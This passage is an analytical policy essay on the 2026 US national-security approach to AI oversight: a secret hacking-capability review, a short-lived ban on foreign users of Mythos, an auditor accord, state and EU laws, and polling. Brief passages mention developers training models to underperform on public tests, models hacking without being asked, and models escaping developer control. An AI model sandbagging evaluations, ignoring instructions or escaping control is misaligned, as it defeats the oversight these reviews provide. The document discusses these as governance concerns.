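1. Officials measure how good a model is at hacking, using a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
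3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

In August officials showed the finished framework to the leading companies but did not publish it. Nolan reports that it apparently covered "state-of-the-art" models that posed a "national-security risk", without clearly defining either phrase. It also seemed to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Makers of open-weight models did not know whether they could submit their models, and feared that customers would prefer government-approved products.

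The framework was still secret a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the hacking tests were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worried officials most. But that is not a reason to hide the rules of the review. In a September 2026 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity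 on the right.

Deudney expected security organisations to be secretive, and in this case they were. The people left uninformed included smaller developers, who might have to follow the rules, and members of Congress who were trying to write a law on the same subject. Representative Lori Trahan, who had proposed such a law, told reporters that AI governance belonged in a civilian agency, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

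### The ban on foreign users

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered both foreign employees of American companies and people in partner countries who defend computer systems against attack. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The department eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them a few days later, less than three weeks after imposing them.

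The ban is the best evidence so far that Deudney's warning applies to AI. A British engineer who uses Mythos to repair a hospital's network makes everyone a little safer, including Americans whose companies depend on the same software. The ban treated that engineer as a danger because of nationality, while doing nothing to stop a criminal in the United States.

The legal method probably explains the ban better than competition with China does, because a rule aimed at China could have named China. The department used an export control directive, and American export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner as sending it abroad. Export controls are designed to keep technology inside the country, so officials who use them will tend to sort people by nationality, even when the danger comes from what those people do.

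The government also pressured OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, a risk analysis company. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". RANE warned that limits like these could help Chinese developers sell competing models.

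Within a month of an order that disclaimed any compulsory licence, officials were deciding who could use two companies' best models, even though Congress had passed no new law. This fits the Copenhagen School's warning about emergency powers better than Deudney's warning about armies. But the restrictions on Mythos and Fable did not last, and OpenAI's public objection and ARI's letter suggest that much of the audience never fully accepted the security claim behind them.

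### Repairing hospitals and banks

The order also includes many preventive measures. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with help from AI companies, to find software flaws, verify them and distribute fixes. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. This work doesn't require identifying an enemy, and it helps protect against both criminals and hostile states. It is similar to the routine advice that Britain's NCSC gives.

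However, the prevention is mostly aimed at misuse. The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and the classified tests measure how well a model can hack. They don't measure whether it will hack without being asked, which is what matters for accidents like those in Britain, since a moderately skilled model that ignores its instructions could cause more trouble than a highly skilled one that follows them.

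The framework itself may do more to address accidents. Nolan mentions an Axios report that companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. This could be a useful precaution, because several serious incidents have involved unreleased models. But as long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the rule exists or companies follow it.

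### An intelligence director and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI, and notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

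Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its heads are national intelligence director Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

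The task force met the six companies in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Putting the country's top intelligence official in charge looks like the outcome Deudney feared, but the measures themselves look more like financial regulation. That may be partly because Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American stock markets, from 2017 to 2020. Internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews are the usual checks on listed companies.

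Auditors have an incentive to please the company that pays them. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditors had approved misleading accounts for years. Congress then created an independent board to inspect auditors and made executives personally responsible for their companies' accounts. The AI accord is voluntary, and AI companies whose auditors find problems face no comparable penalty. It is too early to say whether the accord counts as prevention until the auditors have started work and reported something unwelcome.

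### Rules without a security label

Legislators in California and the European Union dealt with many of the same dangers through ordinary law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, including a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

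The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

| Measure | Who oversees it | Legally binding? | Were the rules public in mid-October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework | Several federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | No | No |
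| White House accord | Company boards, outside auditors and the task force | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office and attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also shows that a public law can protect secrets. A company may omit from its published plan anything that would endanger national security, public safety or its trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized summary.

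These laws do not prove that a government should always avoid the national security label. California has no intelligence agency that could test a model's hacking ability against classified knowledge of real attacks, so its law, SB 53, relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and SB 53 may be open partly because it requires little more than transparency from companies. The EU AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, including some of the most dangerous systems.

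Still, the dangers themselves do not force a government to keep its rules secret. The American approach was also the less demanding one. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued after the 2026 incidents that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and that governments needed mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. California and the EU already had mandatory reporting.

### Talks between governments

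Treating AI as a national security matter gave Britain a reason to stay out of an international agreement that included a rival, China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on making AI inclusive and sustainable, but Britain and the United States refused. A British spokesman said the declaration did not adequately address the harder questions about national security, and later that week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The loss was small because the declaration committed its signatories to very little.

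Some less formal cooperation survived. The renamed British and American institutes stayed in an international network of similar bodies, which compares methods for testing models. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

National security has been an obstacle to agreement on AI between the United States and China, but also a subject on which they have agreed. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, including limits on chip exports that Washington had justified on national security grounds. Six months later, the two presidents made their promise about human control of nuclear weapons.

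In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that avoid national security and deal only with non-military AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and the other is a yearly global dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Developing countries had objected to the Security Council's debates on climate partly because a few powerful states control the Council, whereas every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly.

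The United States opposed the panel anyway, voting against its members in February 2026 when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. American officials objected that the UN was overreaching and should have no central role in governing AI, not that the panel endangered national security. Removing the security label therefore made no visible difference, since a government that dislikes international rules can object to a body that avoids security as easily as to one that deals with it.

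### What Americans think about an AI race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe carried out an early experiment on how such messages affect the public. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read nothing more or one of three short news articles:

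- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- **Arms-race risk:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

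Participants then judged two statements. One supported spending more on military AI even if this worsened the arms race. The other supported working with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

The arms-race message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. None of the other effects was clear, and the nationalist message did not noticeably turn people against cooperation. That result counts against Deudney's argument, because the second statement measures almost directly whether people would accept a loss relative to a rival. In the lake example, a message that raised *k* should have made people less willing to accept such a loss.

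The experiment is a weak test, however, because even the people who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the nationalist message may have had little to add. The failure of the common-humanity message is also hard to interpret. It suggests that appeals to humanity, which Sears thought so important among leaders, add little with the public, but readers may simply have reacted differently to Hawking and Musk.

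People's answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many Americans evidently saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it. On average, they put the chance of cooperation highest for making AI systems share human values (48%) and lowest for preventing abusive surveillance (40%). This fits the view that the two governments can agree more easily on preventing accidents than on matters where their aims conflict.

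### The 59% and the 78%

More recent polls seem at first to show that security language reduces support for oversight. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Support for federal oversight was lowest, at 59%, when the question was about national security testing. It reached 78% for mandatory safety measures. The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows why these figures do not measure the effect of the label:

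| What people were asked | Format | For oversight | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Safety review to catch national security risks, or a focus on AI's opportunities | Choose one | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
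| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | Choose one | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |

The 59% and the 78% come from questions about different policies. The first question included a critic's argument that testing would slow American development. The second asked people to choose between guardrails and no rules at all, which few people want. The question in the third row also mentions national security, but its support was ten points higher than the first's. The format of a question and the alternative it offers probably affect support more than the national security label does.

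The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since both questions ask about a single proposal and include arguments on each side. Republicans' support was almost the same in both, while Democrats' support was eight points lower for national security testing. If the wording caused this, the national security label put off some Democrats without winning over Republicans. That would disappoint anyone who hoped the label would attract conservatives, as in several of the climate experiments. But the two questions also describe different policies, so even this comparison is only weak evidence of the label's effect.

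The institute's report mentions "split-sample experiments", in which different people see different wordings, but the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) do not show this. Almost all of the 1,007 respondents answered each question from the one on formal safety review onwards, and the toplines do not indicate that the national security question went to a smaller group. People who answer several similar questions in a row may also try to be consistent.

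The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral pollster either. *New Polling* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" for action, and the institute wrote the poll questions itself. A poll by ARI, which also campaigns for AI rules, found similar views among Republican voters in May 2026. ARI reported that about 71% of them wanted the law to require independent security testing.

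### Strict rules and a lead over China

In an April 2026 survey, the company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more directly about rivalry. Swartz, who works for the company, reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. More Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. Change Research found a similar result in 2025.

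In the 2025 poll, most of these voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. This suggests that the worry is mainly about China and would exist without any campaign about AI.

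The AI Policy Institute's survey also found support for both competition and cooperation. When asked to choose, 71% of respondents prioritized keeping AI from America's enemies and preserving America's advantage over giving developers freedom to innovate. But 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% opposed it, even though the question included a warning that China might continue without restrictions.

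Polls suggest that the public did not push the government towards a secret, voluntary review. Voters in the June survey favoured, by 65% to 22%, requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for review, and 64% wanted Congress to give CAISI a basis in law so that a later president could not easily abolish it. However, polls cannot show how people would react to a real treaty and a hostile campaign against it.

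### What rivalry would have caused anyway

Much of the American talk about China predates the measures of 2026. The government began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan that described a "race to achieve global dominance" (Wilson Center, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Armies adopt useful technologies whether or not anyone calls them national security matters, so the label did not cause the race itself.

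The new abilities of AI models also explain some of the restrictions. Anthropic limited an earlier version of Mythos to a vetted group of defenders in April 2026, before the executive order and without being told to. It wanted to sell the model but had decided that releasing it to everyone was too dangerous. Giving defenders a head start was therefore a reasonable response to the model's abilities, and the government may have later insisted on trusted partners more because of that example than because of any theory of national security.

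The secret rules and the ban on allies most likely came about because officials gave the problem to agencies that routinely classify information, and used laws that treat foreigners as a risk. Neither rivalry nor the models' abilities explain them. The framework was a strange way to hold back China, since it leaves out open models, which include the leading Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist saying that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The secrecy mostly affected American companies and voters, and the ban cut off friendly governments' defenders.

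Britain's AI institute has "security" in its name and close ties to an intelligence agency, but it disclosed an embarrassing failure and pays for alignment research with foreign partners. CAISI does not have "security" in its name, yet the U.S. government kept the review rules secret. The comparison is rough, partly because Britain has fewer leading developers to protect from foreign competitors, but it suggests that the word "security" matters less than which agency makes the decisions and what legal powers it uses.
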